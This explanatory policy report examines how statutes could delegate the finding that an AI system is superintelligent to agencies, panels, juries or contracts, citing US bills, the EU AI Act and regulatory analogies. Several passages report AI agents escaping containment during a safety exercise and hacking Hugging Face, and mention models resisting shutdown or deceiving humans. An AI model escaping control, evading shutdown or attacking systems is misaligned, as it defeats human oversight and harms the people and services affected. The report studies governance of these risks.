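# Delegating the determination that an AI system is superintelligent to agencies or expert panels

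## What it means to leave the finding to an agency or panel

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Legislators and researchers have drafted several measures to forbid or halt such systems, and all of them require a way to tell whether a particular system qualifies. A determination is an official decision that a system meets a legal description, with consequences for whoever built it.

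A legislature can write a fixed test into the law, usually a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (often called FLOP) used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above roughly 10^24 operations and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Alternatively, the legislature can describe the systems it wants to ban and name a body to decide whether each system meets the description. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would forbid systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" and have a new federal agency enforce the ban.

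Legal scholars have compared these two approaches for decades, calling them rules and standards. Louis Kaplow argued in 1992, in a work that *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes, that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Compute limits fit only half of this pattern, because writing 10^26 into a bill takes almost no work but keeping the figure right takes a lot.

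### From statute to courtroom

A delegated determination has six steps: legal description, information, technical finding, decision, legal effect and court review. The hypothetical case below illustrates them.

Suppose a statute forbids anyone to train or run "an AI system that outperforms human experts at most cognitive work", and a company called Northgate has just finished training a model called N5. Applying that legal description to N5 requires knowing a good deal about the model, and Northgate holds nearly all of the information. The agency might get it from a company report, a tip from an employee, or inspectors who demand access to the model and run it themselves.

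Specialists then test N5 in fifty fields of work. It beats experienced professionals in forty-one and loses in nine, and it does noticeably worse in every field when the testers cut the computing power it may use on each question. These results are the technical finding, the part of a determination that covers what a system can do. An official with legal authority must still decide whether forty-one out of fifty is "most cognitive work", and whether to count the results with more computing power or those with less. Her answer, that N5 meets the description, is the decision.

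The statute then requires Northgate to shut N5 down and lock away its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The company sues, arguing that the official misread "most", that the testers chose the fifty fields badly, and that nobody let it respond to the results before the order went out. A court can uphold the order, strike it down or send it back for a better explanation. It may take a separate ruling to decide whether N5 stays off in the meantime.

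Under a statute that simply bans training above 10^26 operations, most of this does not apply. Officials need only the number of operations used in training. Lawyers might dispute the count but would hardly dispute its meaning. If Northgate used 6 × 10^25 operations to train N5, N5 is lawful, however capable it turns out to be.

The step from a technical finding to a decision is easy to underrate. When a research team claimed in 2023 to have seen "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in an early frontier model, the team and its critics largely agreed about what the model did. More test results would not have settled their disagreement, which, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts, was about whether what the model did counted as AGI.

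Some proposals include a legal description but do not specify who would apply it. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a 2026 bill from Sen. Sanders's office, quotes a call by prominent researchers to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The quoted passage does not identify who would declare that this consensus exists.

### Why drafters hand the question over

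A compute limit fixed in statute becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which estimated that developers could match earlier performance with half the training compute after 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval for that halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the central rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the legislature voted would take about 1.4 × 10^25 two years later. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a much wider range of published estimates, from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year. At the top of that range, the same capability would take fewer than 3 × 10^22 operations after two years. A legislature could in principle write a schedule of falling limits into the statute, but it could not set them with any confidence while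 estimates of the yearly reduction differ by a factor of twenty.

This happened to US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. The regulations defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations per second it could perform, and ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold and fell under the controls. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, recounts how the Clinton administration had to revise the number repeatedly until the metric became obsolete, leaving several years of controls that were "ineffective at best". An AI compute limit would have the opposite problem as it became outdated, because highly capable systems would fall below it.

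Training compute also leaves out much of what makes a system capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways a developer can reach frontier capability while staying under a training limit: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing ones, expanding a model, or using extra computing power when the model answers questions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a related point about "scaffolding", the software that links models together and to other tools. *Beyond Training* still finds compute limits useful as a pre-screen for models that deserve a closer look, which seems about right.

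The natural remedy would be to measure capability directly, but drafters have no agreed measure to use. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, leading attempts to define AGI disagree even about what to measure. The researcher François Chollet, for example, rejects performance as the unit and defines intelligence as efficiency in picking up new skills. AI companies have not agreed on a measure either. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Within weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which calls perplexity an excellent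 research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that perplexity does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two systems could therefore have similar perplexity scores and differ widely in what they can do.

An early draft of California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to avoid delegating. The May 2024 version covered any model trained using more than 10^26 operations, and any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as one trained using that many operations in 2024. The second clause was meant to keep the law from becoming outdated. But someone has to decide what could reasonably be expected of a model, and *Legal Considerations* warns that an agency that set updated numbers under such a clause without explicit authority would invite a court challenge.

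### What they give up

Leaving the finding to an agency or panel first makes it harder to predict whether the law will apply. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, but capabilities generally cannot be measured until training is over. A late answer is tolerable for a law that only requires reports. It is a serious defect in a ban on creating superintelligence, because a finding based on tested capability may arrive when the system already exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as the trigger for a pause because officials can count it objectively and step in early. It also recommends giving regulators the power to revise the threshold quickly, so even this strong defence of a fixed test includes some delegation.

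An agency can usually change a regulation faster than Congress can amend a statute, but delegation can still be slow. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that creating a new agency could take years, and that one of the agency's chief problems will be defining terms and setting precise criteria, the task the legislature wanted to delegate. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US federal agencies, also generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and answer them. *Legal Considerations* estimates that this takes several months to several years, with White House review typically adding several months for significant rules. If the 8.4-month halving held, a compute limit that took two years to finish would be off by a factor of seven on the day it took effect. Agencies can skip steps for "good cause", and the Commerce Department waived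 a 30-day waiting period in October 2023 for a rule on selling AI chips to China.

A broad delegation also lets unelected officials, rather than the elected legislature, decide which systems the law covers. The Institute for Law & AI discusses this concern about overreach in its comments on letting agencies update definitions, along with concerns that changes may surprise companies and that agencies may lack the knowledge to make them well. It recommends predictable periodic reviews, set procedures and a competent, well-resourced body to make the updates. Those measures should help with surprise and lack of knowledge, but they do less to satisfy voters who think Congress should decide where to stop AI development.

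Many drafts mix the two approaches. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained on more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, designate models below that figure. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Commission may amend the threshold itself, whereas California's current law, SB 53, requires only an annual reassessment. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill on catastrophic AI risk, sets a 10^26 threshold that a Commerce Department official may raise by rule, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The summary lists no power to lower the threshold, although the appropriate level falls as training becomes more efficient.

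### Two ways to be wrong

An agency or panel can err by stopping a system that does not meet the legal description (a wrongful halt) or by leaving alone one that does (a missed finding). Fixed tests can produce both errors too because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes, most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries. Any threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A statute can also leave a gap that no official decided on. For example, SB 53 did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

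If the only consequence of a finding is a duty to report, both errors do little harm. A company files a report it didn't need to file, or a regulator's register is missing an entry. Both errors are more serious when the consequence is a halt. Wrongly stopping N5 takes a working product away from its users and perhaps years of revenue from Northgate. Sanders and Casar propose penalties that include a "corporate death penalty" and up to 20 years in prison. Their agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and a court that later sided with the company could not restore a deleted model.

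If an agency or panel fails to recognize a superintelligent system, it allows what the statute exists to prevent. Scher and colleagues believe that could end in human extinction. Even someone who puts the odds far lower has to consider that officials may get no chance to correct the mistake.

Officials cannot reduce both errors just by being careful, because an official who demands stronger evidence before acting will wrongly halt fewer systems but miss more of those the law describes. Northgate's lawyers will challenge an order within days, whereas after a missed finding there is no order to appeal and often no outsider who knows enough to object. US law does at least recognise this problem, since the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* includes "failure to act" in its definition of agency action.

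### Four kinds of decision-maker

An agency is a permanent part of the executive government. If a statute gives it the power, it can act in its own name to demand documents, run tests, decide and issue the order. The body that Sanders and Casar want would be a cabinet-level agency.

An advisory panel, usually made up of outside scientists, writes an opinion that the responsible official may follow or ignore. The same bill would attach a board of this kind to its new agency. The EU's scientific panel has slightly more influence because it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, but the Commission still decides and can act without an alert.

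Changing one sentence of the statute can make the panel's finding binding, by requiring the official to order the halt once the scientists find that the system meets the description. The official still signs the order, but the scientists make the decision. Nobody elected them, and depending on how the legislature wrote the law, no elected person may be able to dismiss them.

An international secretariat is the permanent staff of a treaty organisation. It works for many governments and usually has no police or courts, so its findings have effect only as far as member states act on them. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council that begins with the United States and China governs the agreement, and member states enforce it. A technical body coordinates the restrictions and the checking.

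### General rules and single cases

A legislature can let an agency or panel set the threshold, judge whether a particular system meets it, or do both. The final version of SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have let a state agency set only the compute threshold, starting in 2027, and fixed the rest of the definition. The European Commission can both set the threshold and judge particular systems.

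US law distinguishes rulemaking from adjudication. Rulemaking, such as lowering a compute limit for everyone, produces a rule, which the Administrative Procedure Act defines as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect". Adjudication produces an order, which the Act defines as a final disposition of a matter other than rulemaking, including licensing. Finding that N5 is superintelligent, and that Northgate must therefore switch it off, is adjudication.

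The difference determines who gets a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver landowners facing individual charges for paving a street had a constitutional right to be heard first. Seven years later it refused the same right to an owner protesting a higher valuation of all taxable property in the city, because the increase applied to everyone alike. Northgate's position resembles that of the landowners on the paved street, while a new compute limit resembles the citywide increase, even if only a handful of companies train models large enough to be affected. ACUS (1973), the federal advisory body on administrative procedure, took the view that a matter can have general applicability even if it directly affects only one or a few parties, provided that others may join the class later.

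In practice the two activities overlap. *Administrative Procedure Act*, a legal handbook's chapter on the statute, notes that nothing bars an agency from announcing policy while deciding a single case. The agency might therefore first explain what "most cognitive work" means in its order against N5, and every other developer would have to use that order as a guide to its own models.

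## Who would decide under current proposals

Congress has not yet given anyone the job of deciding whether a system like N5 is superintelligent. Five current proposals would assign that decision, or a similar one, to different decision-makers, including a new cabinet secretary, the Energy Department and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Only the Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence outright, and it is also the least clear about who would make the final decision.

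### The Sanders–Casar ban

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 with a short summary. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not yet released the full text. The press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the target as "machines humans cannot control", a definition no tester could apply. The bill followed on 23 September with a changed definition and became S. 5493 in the Senate.

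In the summary, Sanders and Casar set the threshold at matching human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the introduced bill covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Both changes narrow the ban. Suppose Northgate had an earlier model that equalled professionals in thirty of the fifty test fields, beat them in fifteen and lost in five. The summary's wording would easily cover it. The bill's wording probably would not, because fifteen of fifty fields is not most. N5, which wins in forty-one, would probably fall under either version. It would not meet the definition that Scher and colleagues use in introducing their draft treaty, "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", because it loses in nine fields.

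The summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities, so testers would have to examine N5 as Northgate built it and estimate what a competent engineer could turn it into in, say, a week. They would also need to know which humans to compare it with. N5's test used experienced professionals, but the summary referred only to "human" performance, and a model that outperforms the average adult at tax law may still be much worse than a tax lawyer.

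A system can also qualify without broad ability. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill's second definition covers a system with sufficient capabilities to plan and execute "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Nobody can test that directly, so specialists would have to infer it from narrower abilities, such as breaking into computers or designing pathogens, and then judge whether those abilities together would be enough. Two careful panels could reach different conclusions from the same test results.

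The word "superintelligence" now has a second official use. President Trump said in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). On 29 September he signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", which The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence". A definition in a statute overrides everyday usage, so the order would not extend a ban to ordinary AI such as spam filters. But drafters can no longer assume that officials who write the word mean something rare and dangerous.

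### Six warning signs

The bill would cover many systems before anyone had to decide whether they were superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill applies the term "precursor" to any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence and gives a list of six. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, and it counts use inside the company that built the system as deployment. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

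Existing models already appear to have some of these traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine critical of the bill, notes that the sponsors wrote in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the sponsors' statement makes it hard to dispute that existing models can "automate" it.

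The bill's ban on precursors appears to cover more systems than its pause on advanced AI, and it could last longer, even if Sanders and Casar meant both to stop today's frontier models. The pause covers systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, but the ban, as Reason describes it, has no such threshold. Someone who downloaded a small model that could deceive people would possess a banned system. According to Stan, the pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. If the ban were still in force, the department could charter only advanced systems that had none of the six traits. It may be impossible to build a model that writes excellent software but cannot speed up AI research.

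If most frontier models are already illegal, the important decision is which companies to pursue. The department or a prosecutor could leave one company alone and shut down another without explaining where superintelligence begins. The six traits have the advantage of letting officials act before a superintelligent system exists. A narrower list with measurable thresholds would keep most of that advantage and give officials much less discretion over whom they target.

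### The department, the prosecutor and the jury

Who would have the final say on whether N5 is superintelligent depends on what the government wants to do to Northgate. If it wants to keep N5 off the market, the department would decide. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would write the rules for this process with scientific and technical advice from a new board. It could refuse approval because N5 broke a safety rule, without addressing the harder question of whether N5 is superintelligent.

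Sanders and Casar's summary says the agency would supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of superintelligence. A developer whose model resists shutdown might therefore be allowed to repair it, while a developer whose model counts as superintelligent would lose it. If the government wanted N5 gone, Northgate would have good reason to argue that N5 has a dangerous capability but isn't superintelligent, and the department would have to decide. A court could then review that decision, with the board's advice as part of the evidence.

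Where the penalty is prison, federal prosecutors, who work for the Justice Department, decide whom to charge, and a jury must then find every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court held that this includes elements that require jurors to apply a legal standard to the facts, in that case whether a false statement was "material". If the offence is simply developing or possessing a superintelligence, the jury would likewise have to decide whether N5 is one. Twelve jurors without technical training would hear experts from both sides and decide whether forty-one fields out of fifty are "most".

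Other developers would learn very little from a guilty verdict, because jurors, unlike the department, normally give no reasons. Even after an acquittal, the department could still refuse Northgate approval for N5 on weaker evidence than a criminal conviction requires.

Criminal liability would also extend to reckless violations, as Reason points out. Recklessness usually means knowing of a substantial risk and going ahead anyway. An executive who read a worrying internal test report and let the project continue could face prosecution even if she sincerely believed that N5 fell short of the definition. Some supporters will think that is right for a technology that might kill everyone, but the executive would have to guess how a future jury will understand a phrase on which the department may not yet have ruled.

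Congress could avoid much of this by making it a crime to disobey a department order about a named system. Jurors would then decide whether Northgate had received the order and ignored it, while the department and the courts that review its decisions would settle the technical question. But nobody could then go to prison for building a superintelligence that the department had failed to notice.

S. 5493 will expire with the current Congress in January 2027, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass when it was introduced. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems in repeated rounds. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term once and does not define it. A narrower bill might pass more easily, but someone would still have to decide when AI-assisted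 research becomes self-improvement. In a laboratory where AI already does part of the research, that threshold may be no clearer than the one for superintelligence.

### Hawley and Blumenthal: the Energy Department reports, Congress decides

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part before deploying "advanced" systems, and would pay a daily fine if they deployed without taking part.

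The bill's definition of superintelligence resembles the one in the Sanders–Casar summary, down to the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit". But S. 2938 is much stricter because a system must show *all* the listed characteristics, according to the text of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, lists long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance among them. If N5 answered questions brilliantly but lost track of its task whenever it worked alone for a month, it would fail this definition but could still meet the Sanders–Casar one.

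S. 2938 does not ban superintelligence, so little would depend on a determination that a system is superintelligent. The Energy Department would supply evaluations and risk assessments and develop options for government oversight in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise", including "potential nationalization", according to the text on congress.wiki. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for overseeing advanced AI. Congress would then decide whether and how to act.

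This leaves the largest decision to elected officials, which should satisfy people who don't want unelected officials to make it. It also means an alarming report has no automatic effect. Northgate meets the condition for deployment by taking part in the programme, so it could cooperate fully, receive a very bad assessment and still release N5. Stopping it would take a new law, passed while the system was already running.

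N5 might not enter the programme, because the bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Northgate used 6 × 10^25 in the example above. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would clearly cover the same model. The Energy Secretary could propose another definition by rule, but Congress Docket notes that it would need congressional approval. This keeps lawmakers in control of who has to submit to testing, but makes the definition slower to change.

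### Emergency orders, compute thresholds and outside evaluators

Under the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, the Secretary of Homeland Security would order emergency action after consulting others. A duty to consult normally leaves an official free to reject the advice, so the secretary alone would be responsible for acting or failing to act.

An emergency power addresses a different problem from the Sanders–Casar bill, so it can back up a ban on superintelligence but would be a poor replacement for one. In the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, according to Axios. An official deciding whether to cut off those agents would have wanted to know what they were doing and how to stop it. Whether they exceeded human ability in most fields would hardly have mattered. If N5 were superintelligent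 but ran on Northgate's servers without causing any trouble, the secretary would have little evidence of an emergency, even though a ban is meant to prevent exactly such a system.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are associated with two further texts, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. The first is a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment and which has no formal standing until it is introduced. The technical side of this approach involves the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models within the Commerce Department, and independent verification organisations, which check developers' safety work.

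The Commerce Department official can change which models the FRONTIER Act covers by raising its compute threshold, but doing so does not produce a finding that a particular model is superintelligent. If the official raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, a model trained on 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer be covered, regardless of its capabilities. An outside verifier can learn a great deal about the models that remain covered, but someone with legal authority would have to issue an order in response to an alarming result. CAISI is closer to such authority than a private verifier because it is part of a federal department, but being part of the government does not by itself give a testing body the power to stop the models it tests.

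OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 separates testing from stopping even more sharply. It includes an evaluator that cannot block a release, so the developer makes the final decision. If the evaluator concluded that N5 was superintelligent, Northgate could release the model the same day. Such an evaluator may still do some good, since ignoring a public warning would embarrass a company, and customers, insurers and legislators could react to the warning. That may be enough for a reporting law, but it is not enough for a law meant to impose a halt, because the developer could refuse to stop.

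### The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on

The closest thing to a real expert panel on this question came from a commercial contract. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is close to the description that N5 had to meet. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, held a licence that covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so OpenAI could end some of Microsoft's most valuable rights by making that declaration about its own product.

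The companies later tried to tie the declaration to profit. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test still requires judgment, though it looks more objective than "most economically valuable work". A system's *capability* to generate profit has to be forecast, and two honest accountants could differ by tens of billions of dollars. Profit also depends on prices, competition and marketing, so a mediocre assistant with a billion subscribers might qualify before a far more capable system in a crowded market.

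In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced this arrangement as part of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would include models built after AGI. The fixed dates limited how much either company could lose if the panel was wrong or never met.

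The companies' announcement left out nearly everything a legislature would need to copy the design. It did not name the panellists or explain who would choose them, and it did not give the definition they would apply, the evidence they could demand, or any deadline. The contract may have been more detailed, but outsiders could not judge how independent the panel would have been.

Even a complete contract would have been a poor model for a ban, because it relied on the developer to start the process. The panel was to verify a declaration by OpenAI, which had a reason to make one because verification would end the revenue share. Under a ban, a developer that made the same declaration would lose its product and possibly face prison, so Northgate would never volunteer N5 for review. A statutory panel would need the power to open a case itself, or an official or outsider who could bring one to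 it.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement again and apparently dropped the clause. OpenAI's payments now run to a fixed date, whatever its technology achieves. No declaration is known to have reached the panel, so the episode provides no evidence about whether experts can agree that a system has crossed such a line. But it suggests that two well-advised companies with billions of dollars at stake preferred a fixed date to relying on a panel's decision.

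| Proposal | Who decides | Source of advice or evidence | What follows | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Department of AI for approval and destruction; a jury for criminal guilt | AI Advisory Board | Ban, destruction of the system, up to 20 years in prison | Whether a prosecution must wait for a finding by the department |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Congress | Energy Department tests and reports | A recommendation within 360 days; no automatic halt | What Congress does after an alarming report |
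| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Those the secretary must consult | Emergency order | How to treat a dangerous system that is behaving well |
| FRONTIER Act and Great American AI Act draft | Commerce Department official, for the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold | CAISI and independent verification organisations | A model falls inside or outside the law | Who acts if a covered model proves superintelligent |
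| OpenAI blueprint (June 2026) | The developer | An evaluator | No power to block a release | What a bad evaluation changes |
| OpenAI–Microsoft clause (October 2025 to April 2026) | OpenAI declares, the panel verifies | The panel's own expertise | End of revenue sharing and of some research rights | Who sits on the panel and what definition it applies |

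## Licensing in advance or designation by the regulator

A case against an unwilling developer can begin through licensing or designation. Under licensing, the law forbids an activity until a regulator approves it, so Northgate must apply before it trains, runs or sells N5. Under designation, Northgate may do all of this until the regulator places N5 under special rules, so an official has to notice the model and open a case.

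The two routes differ most when officials are slow. If the agency takes a year to decide on a licence application, N5 stays switched off for that year, as it would after a wrongful halt, and Northgate's managers will press for a decision. Under designation, N5 keeps running while the agency decides, so a delay has the same effect as a missed finding, and Northgate will not press the agency to finish. The burden of proof also normally falls on the applicant under licensing, while under designation it falls on the agency.

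Licensing usually takes more staff, because officials have to read every application, including those for models that turn out to be unremarkable. But they get the evidence in one package, and the applicant pays to produce it. A designating agency can ignore unremarkable models, but it needs staff who can find unreported systems and lawyers who can defend its designations.

### Drugs and reactors

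In US drug regulation, silence from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) means permission in some cases and no permission in others. A company that wants to try a new drug on people first sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. It then waits 30 days, and the trial may begin if the FDA doesn't object in that time.

After several rounds of trials, usually with more patients in each round, the company files a second and much larger application for permission to sell the drug. Physicians, statisticians and chemists at the FDA review the data, inspectors may visit the factory, and the agency may ask a committee of outside experts for advice. The agency then approves the drug or sends a letter listing what is wrong with the application. At this stage, if the agency doesn't respond, the company can't sell the drug, even after the agency's target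 date has passed. An application with clinical data carries a fee of more than $4 million, which helps pay for the reviewers.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes its licensing decisions before the hazard exists. A utility needs the commission's permission to start building the safety-related parts of a power reactor, and a further decision from the commission before loading fuel. The operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 to build and run two new reactors and received a combined licence in 2012. It could not load fuel into the first one until August 2022, when the commission found that the finished reactor met the criteria in the licence.

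### When the danger comes before the product

Requiring a licence to sell a drug works because an unsold drug can hurt only the people in its trials. An AI model, however, may cause harm before its developer offers it to customers. Thieves could copy its weights on the day training ends, and the developer may use it for its own research, with access to internal code and computers, months before launch. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a safety exercise, so requiring a licence to sell them would not have prevented the attack.

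A licensing law for AI would therefore need a series of approvals closer to that for reactors, with one before training, another before internal use and a third before release. But a reactor's designers can calculate a great deal about its behaviour from the drawings. Officials can learn from a training plan how much computing power and data Northgate will use, but much less about what N5 will be able to do.

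Officials could deal with part of this problem by licensing training in stages. Training N5 took 6 × 10^25 operations, so the licence might have required Northgate to stop for tests at 1.5 × 10^25 and again at 3 × 10^25. The agency could then assess two weaker versions of the model before the full one existed. The tests would still miss abilities that appear only when engineers later add tools or more computing power per question.

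Internal use is also harder to define than loading fuel. Developers run a model constantly while they train it, if only to measure its progress, so a statute that forbade all "use" before approval would forbid the tests that approval depends on. A workable rule might instead require approval before N5 can first change the company's code or reach the internet.

### How the EU designates a model

The EU's AI Act has a detailed procedure for designating "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category far broader than superintelligence. Such models are not banned, but their developers must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarises.

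Training N5 took well over 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in the category. Northgate would therefore have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that N5 would cross it. *Recital 112*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, explains that the date is early because developers allocate computing power well in advance. A company that has booked computers for a run of 6 × 10^25 operations knows before training starts that it will pass 10^25.

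Northgate may send arguments with the notice. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it would have to show that N5 "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This would be hard to show for a model that beats professionals in forty-one fields, though a developer whose expensive training run had failed might manage it. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the category.

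The article sets no deadline for the Commission's reply and does not require the developer to withhold the model from the market while it waits. N5 can therefore be sold in the meantime, though the duties presumably apply because it entered the category by crossing the threshold.

Designation in the strict sense matters for models that the compute threshold misses. Suppose a rival of Northgate built a model as capable as N5 with 8 × 10^24 operations. No presumption would apply, and the rival might sincerely believe it had nothing to report. The Commission could still designate the model under the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks, and reach, which the annex presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business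 users in the EU. Reach is a sensible criterion when the concern is harm across a market, but it would be misleading in a test for superintelligence because the most worrying model might have no outside users.

According to the European Commission, the scientific panel that can alert it to such a model has 60 independent experts, mostly academics, who serve renewable 24-month terms. Under the procedure in SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs at least a simple majority of the members, which is 31 votes if all the seats are filled. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model belongs in the category or poses a concrete risk at EU level, but the European Commission's *Article 90* requires it to state the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then demand information, but if it does nothing, the model stays outside the category.

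A developer can ask for reassessment six months after a designation if it has new and detailed reasons, and must wait another six months if the Commission refuses. A developer can bear six months of extra paperwork, but if designation meant switching N5 off, the same wait could ruin a company that the officials had misjudged. A law imposing a halt would therefore need a much faster reassessment process.

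There has been little time to test the procedure. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but The Star reported that companies had until August 2026 to comply. The panel's power to issue alerts also dates from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, seems not to have changed the procedure, because the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 marks the package's changes and shows none in Articles 51 and 52.

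On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on models escaping control, how well people can monitor them, and recursive self-improvement. The European Commission mentions no alert in its account of the panel's work, last updated in November. According to PPC Land (2026), the Commission also obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos model by negotiation, confirming the agreement in June. Because large models enter the category through the compute presumption, the Commission could go for years without having to defend a contested designation in court.

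The Act leaves out what a superintelligence law would most need to cover. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that it regulates only models placed on the EU market, not the research and development before that. A company that intends to keep N5 for its own researchers may therefore not have to give notice, though it would have to give early notice if it planned to sell N5 in Europe.

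### MetLife and the Financial Stability Oversight Council

In finance, the United States has already tried designating powerful companies case by case. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can place a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. To do so, it must find that the company's distress, or the nature of its activities, "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States".

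FSOC told the insurer MetLife in July 2013 that it was under consideration for designation. FSOC had already screened the company in two stages without its knowledge. Over the next year FSOC's staff met MetLife's representatives twelve times, and the company handed over more than 21,000 pages. FSOC proposed the designation in September 2014, held a hearing in November and voted 9–1 in favour in December, 17 months after it first notified MetLife.

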